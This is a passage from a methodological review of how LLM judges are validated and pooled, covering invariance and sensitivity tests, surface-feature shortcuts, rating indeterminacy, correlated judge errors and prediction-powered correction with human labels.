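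Young recommends reporting the range of results across classifiers, for example 69.7% to 82.6%. A range is appropriate when the classifiers are all trying to measure the same thing. When their definitions differ, reporting a separately named rate for each definition would be more informative.

### Expert instruments in three counselling corpora

The German counselling study gives a more favourable result. Hallmen and André collected 195 simulated conversations from training programmes at one university. Medical students discussed tick bites with patients or vaccination with parents, and student teachers spoke with parents about school. An expert had rated each conversation overall from 1 to 5.

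Four judges, all small open models, read the transcripts and scored constructs such as empathy and coherence. Two of the judges scored constructs from established instruments, a communication scale called the Berlin Global Rating and a checklist of empathic techniques. A statistical model trained on two of the three corpora then used these scores to predict the experts' overall ratings in the third. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.52, or 0.53 with added measures of voice and facial expression. Training the full model on other conversations from the same corpus gave only 0.42, partly because each corpus is small.

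Hallmen and André tested what the expert instruments contributed by changing one judge's prompt while keeping the model and transcripts the same. The correlation was 0.321 with five generic qualities and 0.414 with eight constructs based on the experts' instruments, each explained in one line. Adding the instruments' detailed descriptions of each score level raised it only to 0.418, so nearly all of the benefit came from the choice of constructs.

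They also correlated individual constructs with the expert ratings in each corpus. These are some of the most and least stable:

| Construct | Tick bites | Vaccination | Parent and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All phases of the conversation present | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Coherence | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Overall grade | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Empathy (Berlin scale) | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| Structuring | −0.09 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
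| Verbal expression (Berlin scale) | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Hallmen and André conclude that descriptions of observable behaviour transfer better than items taken directly from a rating scale. The top and bottom rows support this, but the overall grade was stable even though it is a very general scale item, and structuring was not stable even though it is a described technique. With 53 to 85 conversations per corpus, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.11 to 0.14, so the order of the constructs could change in new data.

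The transfer was easier in one respect than in the faithfulness study, because expert ratings provided a fixed target and the statistical model could learn how much weight to give each construct. The three programmes also used overlapping techniques and similar final ratings. Correlations with a single overall rating are convergent evidence, but they do not show that the judges' empathy score measures empathy rather than general conversational skill.

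The result also concerns ranking rather than exact scores. Conversations that the experts rated 2 had an average prediction of 3.28, and those rated 5 averaged 3.94. Hallmen and André accordingly do not claim that their judges' scores are equivalent to those from the original instruments. A training programme could use the predictions to decide which conversations to review first, but it would need to calibrate them before setting a pass mark.

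## Can scores agree across channels and still be wrong?

A judge that approves every answer provides no information about the answers, but it would pass any test that counts changed verdicts. Its verdict stays the same across repeats, prompt wordings and output formats, and it agrees perfectly with any other judge that approves everything.

Chen and colleagues therefore turn their two conditions for a valid judge, given in the first section, into rates. If *J*(*x*) is the verdict on a text *x*, *T* is an edit that preserves the construct and *U* is a small edit that changes it, the rates are

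$$S=\Pr\left[J(Tx)=J(x)\right]\qquad\qquad R=\Pr\left[J(Ux)\neq J(x)\right]$$

Invariance (*S*) is how often the verdict stays the same when it should, and sensitivity (*R*) is how often it changes when it should. A judge with perfect invariance can have any level of sensitivity. The judge that approves everything has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, while a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. Both average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report the two rates separately.

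Whether an edit preserves the construct depends on the criterion being scored, not on the size of the edit. Rewriting a paragraph in a formal style changes its tone but not its factual claims. Replacing "some" with "all" changes only one word but can make a true claim false.

### Overstated scientific claims

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges react when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A language model edited sentences in one of two ways. Scope edits widen the set of cases a claim covers, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Strength edits make the claim more forceful without changing which cases it covers, for instance by deleting "may" or adding "substantially".

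People decided which edits overstated the evidence, so that the test did not only compare models with each other. Three readers checked 478 pairs of sentences against the evidence, without knowing which sentence was the original. Any two readers agreed on 85.2% of the pairs on average, and the majority confirmed that 246 of the 288 edits designed to overstate a claim did so. The LLM judges came from different model families than the models that wrote and checked the edits.

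Seven judges graded the sentences, and the team turned the grades into verdicts using a cut-off that kept each judge's invariance at or above 0.90. At that cut-off, mean invariance was 0.945 and mean sensitivity was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that people had confirmed. The paper does not report separate results for the study's four domains.

| Edit | Effect on the claim | Verdicts that changed |
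|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" becomes "all") | wider scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring domain | wider scope | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | wider scope | 35.8% |
| Larger population | wider scope | 29.9% |
| Conditions of the finding removed | more strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | more strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed ("may") | more strength | 21.0% |
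| Clauses reordered | none | 8.4% |
| More formal style | none | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | none | 2.9% |

The judges did detect some overstatement, since their verdicts changed almost six times as often after a real change as after a harmless one. The high invariance is also partly due to the chosen cut-off. A looser one would have raised sensitivity but produced more false alarms.

Even so, choosing a judge by its stability would have meant choosing one of the least sensitive. GLM 4.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout had the highest invariance, at 0.979 each, and the lowest sensitivity, at 0.168 and 0.093. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 0.561, with an invariance of 0.917.

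A majority vote among the seven judges would also have been wrong in most cases. On average, 79% of the verdicts stayed the same after a hedge was removed, so at least four of the judges must have missed the change in at least 63% of cases.

Mean sensitivity was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength. The gap of 0.121 (interval 0.052 to 0.189) had the same direction for all seven judges, although for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.003. The two categories overlap, however. Removing the conditions of a finding is an edit of strength, but the judges reacted to it more often than to two of the four edits of scope. A regrouping that the team tried afterwards, which separates explicit statements of scope from words such as "may" and "substantially", explained the differences between edits somewhat better. It is safer to conclude that these judges often overlook small words that express certainty or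 degree. (The paper's abstract also reports that scope and strength respond in opposite directions when a model is told to be accurate, but the main text lists that experiment as not yet run.)

Several features of the design probably made the judges less sensitive. All seven are small or low-cost models. They graded sentences one at a time, whereas the people compared two side by side, which makes a one-word change easier to notice. Some judges also used so few different grades that a slightly worse sentence could get the same grade as the original.

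The invariance figure is probably too favourable because it excludes edits that lengthen a sentence. The annotators did not agree that these edits were harmless. Some of the filler, such as "as is well known", added a claim, and one annotator thought that describing a thing more precisely changed the sentence's meaning.

### Labels that a word count can predict

Agreement with human labels, the usual evidence for a judge's validity, is informative only if the judge could not have reached the same labels without assessing the construct. Chen and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that used only the length of an answer, counts of features such as punctuation and hedges, or short sequences of characters. Given two answers, the classifiers picked the preferred one this often:

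| Label set | Correct choices (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| A training corpus labelled by how each answer was generated | 99.6% |

A judge could agree almost perfectly with the labels in the last row by recognising a style. The public sets are much better, but a judge that matched 70% of the MT-Bench votes would barely have done better than a classifier using only surface features. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between human agreement and the best surface classifier's agreement. If that difference is close to zero, we can learn nothing about the judge from its agreement with the labels, however high.

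Length is hard to control. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's designers tried to keep the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones, so that a judge could not succeed by favouring length. In the released set, the preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so a judge can beat chance by favouring shorter answers. RM-Bench, which presents every pair in three styles, came closest to chance.

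These results show that shortcuts exist, but not whether judges use them. The classifiers learned from labels in the same set, unlike an off-the-shelf judge. In the two cases where the team could train a classifier on one set and test it on another, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.157 and 0.109. Some surface features are also legitimate signs of quality. For example, a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one.

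Chen and colleagues also argue that leaks are easy to miss when testing single answers instead of pairs. Their evidence here is weaker, because it compares chance-corrected figures for single answers with raw percentages for pairs. When both are chance-corrected, the figure for pairs is higher in two of the four public sets and lower in the other two.

### When more than one rating is defensible

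Agreement with a label is also hard to interpret if the item has no single correct label. Suppose raters must call a sarcastic comment either "toxic" or "not toxic", and 40% choose "toxic", so the majority label is "not toxic". If 30% of those who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", then 58% of raters (0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) find "toxic" reasonable. A platform that hides comments when at least half of raters find "toxic" reasonable would hide this one, despite its majority label.

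Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compared forced choices, where a rater gives one rating, with response sets, where a rater gives every rating they find reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, selecting the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices gave results up to 31% worse than selecting it by response sets.

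The problem arises because people and judges may resolve the same doubt differently. A preprint of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports both kinds of rating from eight models. When a model had chosen the negative rating for a summary's fluency, the estimated chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53% across the models. Two judges can therefore make the same forced choice or different ones, whether or not they have the same view of a summary.

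The preprint evaluated each selected judge on two practical tasks, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how common a property is. In one case, ranking judges by a standard measure of agreement on forced choices led to the selection of GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

However, the human response sets were simulated. The existing collections contained only forced choices, so the team assumed a rate at which people would have accepted a second rating, and varied it. The 31% is the worst result under these assumptions, not an estimate of the usual loss. When people rarely accepted a second rating, comparing the full distribution of forced choices did almost as well as using response sets.

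The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. A team that has already collected forced-choice ratings can ask people to rate a small sample with and without that option. In the preprint, 100 items rated both ways worked nearly as well as knowing the exact relation between the two kinds of rating. Without this check, low agreement may underrate a judge whose ratings are defensible, and high agreement may only mean that the judge breaks ties the same way the raters do.

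### Five criteria and one impression

A detailed rubric should make an overall verdict easier to interpret if the judge applies the criteria separately and bases its verdict on them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, the benchmark Yorke used to study changing verdicts. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

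The criteria produced almost the same rankings, with correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. The halo effect described in the previous section would explain this, but so would real differences between models, because a strong model may write answers that are both more correct and more complete. Edits that change only one criterion, like those of Chen and colleagues, could distinguish between these explanations.

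To test whether the verdicts followed the rubric, the team tried to predict the overall score *o* from the five criterion scores *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>5</sub>:

$$o=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_j+\varepsilon$$

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, in case a judge combined the criteria in a more complicated way. The better version left these shares of the variance unexplained:

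| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges do not follow their own rubric. This is convincing for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, whose verdicts had little to do with its scores on the criteria. For the other judges, the figures probably overstate the problem. The prompt told the judge to consider how much each criterion mattered in the subject area, but the regression used the same weights for every question. A judge could therefore follow the instructions exactly and still leave some variance unexplained, and random variation between calls would add more. The four judges are also old by now, and their unexplained variance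 ranged from 26% to 90%, so the result depends strongly on the model.

The benchmark's published ranking hides these differences because it combines the verdicts into a single strength rating for each system. The five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in those ratings. But combining 500 questions removes most of the variation between individual verdicts, so this near-perfect fit doesn't show that the judge applied the rubric to any particular answer.

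### Answers known to be right or wrong

Another way to test a judge is to give it answers whose correctness is known. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) did this in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, a study of AI agents that read each other's opinions. An agent answered a question, read statements attributed to six other people, and answered again. Judges then rated the truthfulness of the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the statements and once with them.

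The statements affected both the answers and the ratings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, six wrong statements raised the average estimated probability that the agent endorsed the wrong claim from 14.2% to 32.6%. When shown the statements, Mistral 7B tended to rate the same answer higher if they were all correct and lower if they were all wrong. Gemma 2 9B did the opposite.

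Guerra and colleagues combined the ratings in a statistical model that allowed for each judge's severity and its reaction to the statements. The model passed the standard checks for stable estimates, but these checks can't show whether the ratings measure truthfulness. The team therefore had four small open judges rate the correct answer and a wrong answer to each of 1,500 benchmark questions. The correct answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, and 26.7% of the correct answers were rated 3 or lower. Chance-corrected agreement between these judges on the agents' answers was low (Krippendorff's alpha 0.235).

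When the prompt included the correct answer, the share of correct answers rated 4 or 5 rose from 73.3% to 97.5%. This exaggerates the benefit of a reference answer, because the judge was comparing the correct answer with an identical copy, using a rubric for consistency instead of truth. The 73.3% may be too low for ordinary use, because two of the three benchmarks are multiple-choice, and some of their answers may be hard to assess without the other options. Larger judges would probably also do better.

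### What agreement with people supports

People make mistakes and disagree with each other, so we shouldn't expect an LLM judge to match them perfectly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes 85% of the time when ties were left out, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. For many broad judgements of quality, a judge can thus match people about as well as they match each other.

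Agreement with human votes is good evidence of a judge's validity when the construct is human preference. A company that wants to know which of two chatbots its users would prefer can rely on a judge that shows this agreement, provided that the votes came from similar users making similar requests. If those users prefer longer answers, a judge that favours length predicts their preference correctly, and its reliance on surface features is not a flaw for this purpose.

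The same agreement is much weaker evidence when the votes stand in for another construct, such as accuracy. Voters and judges may both favour long, fluent answers, which would raise agreement without making either more accurate. The surface classifiers' 67.4% on MT-Bench is more than half of the way from chance to the 81% agreement between people. (The two figures come from different selections of votes, so this comparison is rough.)

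The review by Yang and colleagues and the experiment on overstated claims both suggest that agreement on overall quality does not necessarily carry over to narrow criteria. Such agreement therefore supports ranking clearly different systems by general preference, or choosing which answers people should review first. It does not support claiming that one system overstates its evidence less than another, or labeling a single answer.

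For those uses, a team needs items whose correct verdicts it already knows. When correct answers exist, it can mix right and wrong answers into the items the judge scores, preferably with wrong answers that are nearly right, like the decoys in Zhu's exercise. When there is no answer key, it can make small edits to its own texts, some harmless and some not, and measure invariance and sensitivity together. People have to decide which edits matter. Chen and colleagues used a model for this in an early version of their procedure, and it rejected all 12 verified edits that strengthened a claim because it identified each change but classified it as unimportant.

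## When is it justified to pool scores?

When scores from several prompts or judges disagree, teams often average them. An average can be calculated from any set of numbers, so a team first has to establish what its average estimates, which depends on what differs between the scores.

| Pooled over | What the average estimates | What remains in it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | The expected score in one channel | Effects of the wording, scale and judge |
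| Wordings | The expected score across acceptable wordings of one instrument | The judge's own errors |
| Judges | The view of this panel, or of similar judges if the panel is a sample of them | Errors that the judges share |
| Instruments | A composite whose meaning depends on the weights | Differences in what the instruments measure |

Averaging over repeats is the least controversial kind of pooling because the question and the judge stay the same. Averaging over instruments is the most doubtful, since they may measure different things. Young's two methods classified 97.3% and 53.9% of the reasoning traces with sycophancy hints as faithful. Their average, 75.6%, is neither the share of traces that mention the hint nor the share that admit its influence. A composite can still be useful, as a final course grade is, but whoever builds it has to choose and defend the weights.

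### When the weights decide the sign

In the invented example from the audit section, a retrieval step gained 0.6 points in the direct channel and lost 0.4 when the judge also saw a summary. If the second channel has weight *w* and the first has the rest, the pooled gain is

$$G(w)=0.6\,(1-w)-0.4\,w=0.6-w$$

With equal weights, the pooled gain is +0.1, so the step appears to help. The gain is zero when the channel that got worse has a weight of 0.6, and negative above that. A reader who sees only "+0.1" can't tell that the channels moved in opposite directions or that the sign of the gain depends on the weights.

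Teams can set such weights without noticing. Averaging one prompt without the summary and three with it gives the second channel a weight of 0.75 and a pooled gain of −0.15. If the same judgments in the second channel were recorded on a scale twice as wide, its gain would be −0.8, and equal weights would give a pooled gain of −0.1 instead of +0.1. Converting scores to a common range or dividing them by their standard deviation therefore also sets weights.

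When both gains are positive, any average of them with positive weights is also positive, so the choice of weights can change the size of the average but not its sign.

### The effective number of judges

Pooling judges reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose each of *n* judges has errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

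$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

With independent errors, *n*<sub>eff</sub> judges would have a variance of *σ*²/*n*<sub>eff</sub>. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9/4.52, or 1.99 independent judges. Three judges would count as 1.60 and 32 as 2.19, and the count stays below 1/0.44, or 2.27, however many judges are added. The formula leaves out any error that is the same on every item. If all the judges score every answer a point too high, their average is also a point too high, whatever the correlation.

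*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the figure of 0.44, measured on RewardBench with nine judges from seven model families. Kohli also used three sets of language-inference items, each labeled by 100 people. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more likely of two explanations. An error is a verdict that differs from the benchmark's label, which for these three sets is the human majority label.

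| Items | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. On MNLI, the average correlation was only 0.047 higher for judges from the same family than for judges from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

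Some of this correlation comes from ambiguous items, on which any group of raters would make more errors. Kohli's comparison with people drew ten labels per item at random from the human answers. The draws were independent for any given item, yet the formula gave only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. A fair standard for nine judges is therefore perhaps four or five effective votes. The predictions in the last column allow for difficulty only by sorting items into three groups by how much people disagreed. Even with ten groups, 66% to 87% of the gap between predicted and actual results remained on the three inference sets.

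The effective number of votes also depends on the panel's purpose. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three collections and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes among 32 judges when it counted errors as Kohli did. When the aim was to reproduce the distribution of human labels on each item (such as 60% "implies" and 40% "neither"), the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels.

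### Unanimous and wrong

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common practice of treating a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence. Unanimous verdicts were more accurate in Kohli's MNLI data, where the majority was right on 90.9% of the 319 unanimous items and 63.1% of the others. But 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges had been independent.

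Results were worse on a harder task. In a company report, *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had a model look at two versions of a web page and predict which had won a real test with customers. The sixteen votes per test carried about as much information as two independent votes. On new tests, the panel was unanimous 33 times. It had also been unanimous on 31 of those tests in an earlier run, and it gave the same verdict both times on all 31, but agreement with the real outcomes was no better than chance (Cohen's kappa −0.10). The sample is too small to establish that unanimous votes are useless on this task, but it shows that they can be repeatable without being accurate. Fifteen human experts also predicted the outcomes at chance level, even though they agreed with each other moderately well (kappa 0.53), and their predictions carried about as much information as those of 1.8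 independent experts.

To separate shared blind spots from shared difficulty, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, audited 18 models from six families on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models *i* and *j*, they estimated the difficulty of question *t* from the other 16 models. They then compared the pair's joint failures with the number expected from two independent models:

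$$\text{excess}_{ij}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,(Y_{it}Y_{jt}-p_{it}\,p_{jt})$$

Here *Y* is 1 for a failure, *p* is the model's chance of failing at that difficulty, and *a*<sub>t</sub> is the share of the other models that answered correctly. Joint failures on easy questions therefore count most. A second measure is how often two failing models choose the same wrong option, beyond what that option's general popularity would predict. Dependence was significant within and between families on both measures.

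Three of the models then judged answers to different questions. A judge's approvals were mistaken more often when its failures overlapped more with those of the model it was judging. The rank correlations were 0.508 and 0.520 for the two measures, and 0.441 and 0.457 on a separate mathematics benchmark. However, approvals are also mistaken more often when a model gives fewer correct answers, so differences in ability may explain part of the correlation. The first measure's result on mathematics is also fragile, falling from 0.441 to 0.275 when the team weighted questions by the square of *a*<sub>t</sub>.

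### Combining votes that are not independent

The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, is the best-known alternative to a majority vote. It estimates the true labels and each judge's error rates together from the votes alone, and gives more weight to judges that seem more accurate. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true label is known.

An invented example illustrates what goes wrong otherwise. Judge A is right 70% of the time, B is an exact copy of A, and C is right 80% of the time. A and B vote "yes", C votes "no", and both answers are equally common. If we treat the three votes as independent, the odds in favour of "yes" are

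$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=1.36$$

and "yes" wins. But B adds no information. Without its vote the odds are 0.58, and "no" is the better answer.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, replaced the independence assumption with a model from physics. If *J*<sub>j</sub> is 1 when judge *j* votes "yes" and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label *y*, is proportional to

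$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Big)$$

The *h* terms describe each judge's tendency to vote "yes", and *W*<sub>jk</sub> describes how strongly judges *j* and *k* tend to do so together. If every *W* is zero, the judges are independent given the label, as in Dawid–Skene. If *W* depends on the true label, the amount of agreement is evidence about that label. In an extreme case analysed in the paper, every judge votes "yes" half the time whatever the true label, but the judges mostly vote alike only when it is "yes". A single vote then gives no information about the label, so a method that assumes independence can only guess the more common one, while a method that uses the agreement makes almost no errors once there are enough judges.

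With ten judges on three real tasks, accuracy was:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same *W* for both labels | Ising, separate *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Correctness of a summary | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

These gains seem to contradict Kohli, who found that Dawid–Skene closed at most about a tenth of the gap to independent voting, but Kohli did not test Ising models. Kohli's conclusion that "no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote" is too strong, because the effective number describes the variance of an equally weighted average and does not limit how much information another rule can extract from the pattern of votes.

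The Ising comparison leaves out the best single judge, and its majority-vote baseline is weak, with 56.1% accuracy on a roughly balanced set. With ten judges and separate couplings, the model has 90 values of *W* to estimate, so fitting it requires many items. The theory does not yet cover the approximate fitting method the team used. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest first checking whether the judges' votes remain correlated after allowing for the probable true labels.

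Kuai and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, which gives less weight to judges that share failures with each other or with the model they are judging. On 500 held-out questions, it raised the accuracy of a three-judge panel from 84.7% to 88.2%. Weighting by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so accounting for shared failures added only 0.1 percentage points.

### The case for panels

Kohli's argument against panels compares them with the best single judge, as does *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which found no clear advantage for the median of three or four judges on any of seven sets of graded answers. But a team needs labels to identify the best judge, and the best judge changes with the task. In Kohli's study, it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Without labels, the realistic alternative to a panel is a judge of unknown quality. The panel's accuracy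 on MNLI was 72.0%, which is 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%, calculated from their published error rates. As Kohli notes, the 2024 study that popularised panels also compared them with the average judge.

Pooling across judges can also improve rankings of systems. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings from LLM judges with reference rankings on five benchmarks. On four of them, averaging across judges gave a higher rank correlation than using one judge, for example 0.885 instead of 0.787 on a set of summaries. On the fifth, MT-Bench, the correlation was slightly lower (0.971 instead of 0.986).

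A well-chosen panel can be slightly more accurate than a panel of the strongest judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The replacements ranked 15th to 32nd in accuracy, and the judges they replaced ranked in the top six. In all eight tests, the new panel was more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and its errors were more diverse. Finding such replacements requires labels.

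### Ranking systems without true labels

A team with no labels can still recover the correct ranking under certain conditions. Vossler and colleagues worked out these conditions by assuming an unlimited number of items, which removes sampling error.

Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer, accepts a share *q*<sub>1</sub> of the good ones and rejects a share *q*<sub>0</sub> of the bad ones. If a share *θ* of a system's answers is good, the judge passes

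$$p=(1-q_0)+(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta$$

*p* ranks the systems correctly if the judge accepts good answers more often than bad ones (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> > 1) and its error rates are the same for every system. Under these conditions *p* rises with *θ*, although the true values of *θ* remain unknown. If each judge may treat its own answers differently, at least two judges and four systems are necessary.

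The second condition is hard to meet. It fails in Schultzberg's customer-support example, where the judge was stricter with the new version's good replies and gave that version the lower score even though it was better.

With three or more grades, even these conditions are not enough. In the invented example below, a judge grades two systems from 1 to 3 and treats both alike.

| | Share of 1s, 2s and 3s | True average if the judge is always right | True average if it gives half of the 3s a 2 |
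|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20%, 60%, 20% | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| System B | 35%, 35%, 30% | 1.95 | 2.25 |

System A is better if the judge is accurate, but system B is better if the judge is too strict with the best answers. The grades fit both explanations equally well, so grading more answers would not show which is correct. Merging the grades into pass and fail doesn't solve this either, because the error rate for "fail" would then depend on each system's mix of 1s and 2s.

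This result concerns each judge's grades separately. The pattern of grades across judges contains more information, but using it requires an assumption about how the judges' errors are related, as in Dawid–Skene. Vossler and colleagues instead express their assumptions as priors and test how much the ranking changes when they vary those priors. Their 95% intervals contained a system's true rank 85% to 100% of the time on four benchmarks, but only 56% of the time on Omni-MATH, which has three grades. Intervals based on a simple average of the judges contained the true rank only 9% of the time on one benchmark.

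### Correcting the average with human labels

A small set of human labels removes the need for most of these assumptions. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average on many unlabelled items and subtracts its average error on a few labelled ones. With *Ŷ* for the judge's score, *Y* for the human one and a bar for an average, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{unlabelled}}-\left(\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{labelled}}-\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

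Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,900 unlabelled replies. People label another 100 replies, drawn at random, and pass 63 of them. The judge passes 72 of the same 100, including 12 that people failed, and fails 3 that people passed. Its pass rate on these 100 is 9 points too high, so the corrected pass rate is 70 − 9 = 61%.

PPI++, the version that gave the best results in Fiedler's comparison of two models, also chooses how much to rely on the judge:

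$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,(\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Setting *λ* = 0 gives the human average alone, and *λ* = 1 gives the estimate above. In the example, a *λ* of about 0.69 gives the most precise estimate.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70.0% | ±2.1 |
| Human labels alone | 63.0% | ±9.5 |
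| Prediction-powered inference | 61.0% | ±7.7 |
| PPI++ | 61.6% | ±7.1 |

Using the judge alone appears the most precise, but the resulting interval ignores the judge's bias. The method estimates the human pass rate whatever the value of *λ*. Unlike the weights in the example with opposite gains, *λ* affects only the precision of the estimate.

How much labelling this saves depends on the correlation *r* between judge and human scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective number of labels as

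$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1-r^2\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)}$$

where *m* is the number of labelled items and *N* the total number of items. In the example *r*² is 0.46, so 100 labels are worth about 176. Arawjo recommends an *r*² of at least 0.4 and advises against using the judge at all below 0.2.

Results on real votes from Chatbot Arena support that advice. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often people preferred one model to another, using human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons per pair of models. For some pairs, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the correction formula that Lee and colleagues recommend. But by a rough calculation, the human labels alone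 would give intervals about 25 points wide, so these judges, which often disagreed with the voters, saved no labelling.

The correction is only as good as the labelled sample, which has to meet several requirements:

- The team must draw the labelled items at random from the items it wants to describe. Labelling only the difficult or disputed ones would misstate the average error. (Most versions also assume that earlier results do not influence which items people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where they do.)
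- Nobody may use these items to choose the judge or improve its prompt, since its errors on them would then be unusually small.
- A comparison of systems needs labels for every system. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each and sets a minimum of 15. If the systems answered the same questions, people should label all the systems' answers to each sampled question.
- The human labels must measure the intended construct, because the method treats them as the truth.

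Arawjo tested the correction on a panel of six judges from six providers, who scored 860 student essays on four topics. The judges' average scores agreed well with those of two trained raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa 0.66). The panel's raw scores differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (*p* = 0.47), and the corrected analysis also found no significant difference (*p* = 0.31). The panel had overrated one topic and underrated another, and averaging six judges did not remove this error. With the correction, the 30 human labels per topic were as informative as about 47 would be without it.

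### Conditions for pooling

A team can test whether pooling is justified before it reports an average. If any condition below fails, the team should report the scores separately or correct them before pooling them.

1. **The scores measure the same construct.** Experts should confirm that the wordings are equivalent, and a multitrait-multimethod matrix can test scores from different judges or instruments.
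2. **The scales are linked wherever levels matter.** A pass mark requires this. A ranking does not if every judge scores every system, but a judge that uses a wider range of scores still has more influence on the average.
3. **The channels agree on the direction of the effect.** The team should calculate the gain in each channel and compare any disagreement with the variation between repeats. If the signs clearly differ, it should report both gains and the weight at which the pooled sign changes.
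4. **The team has measured how strongly the errors correlate.** This requires labelled items from the same task, and Kohli's estimates became stable at about 200. Kohli advises caution if the effective number is less than half the actual number of judges, but that ratio falls with every judge added, even when the judge helps. It is more useful to check on separate items whether the panel is more accurate than its best member.
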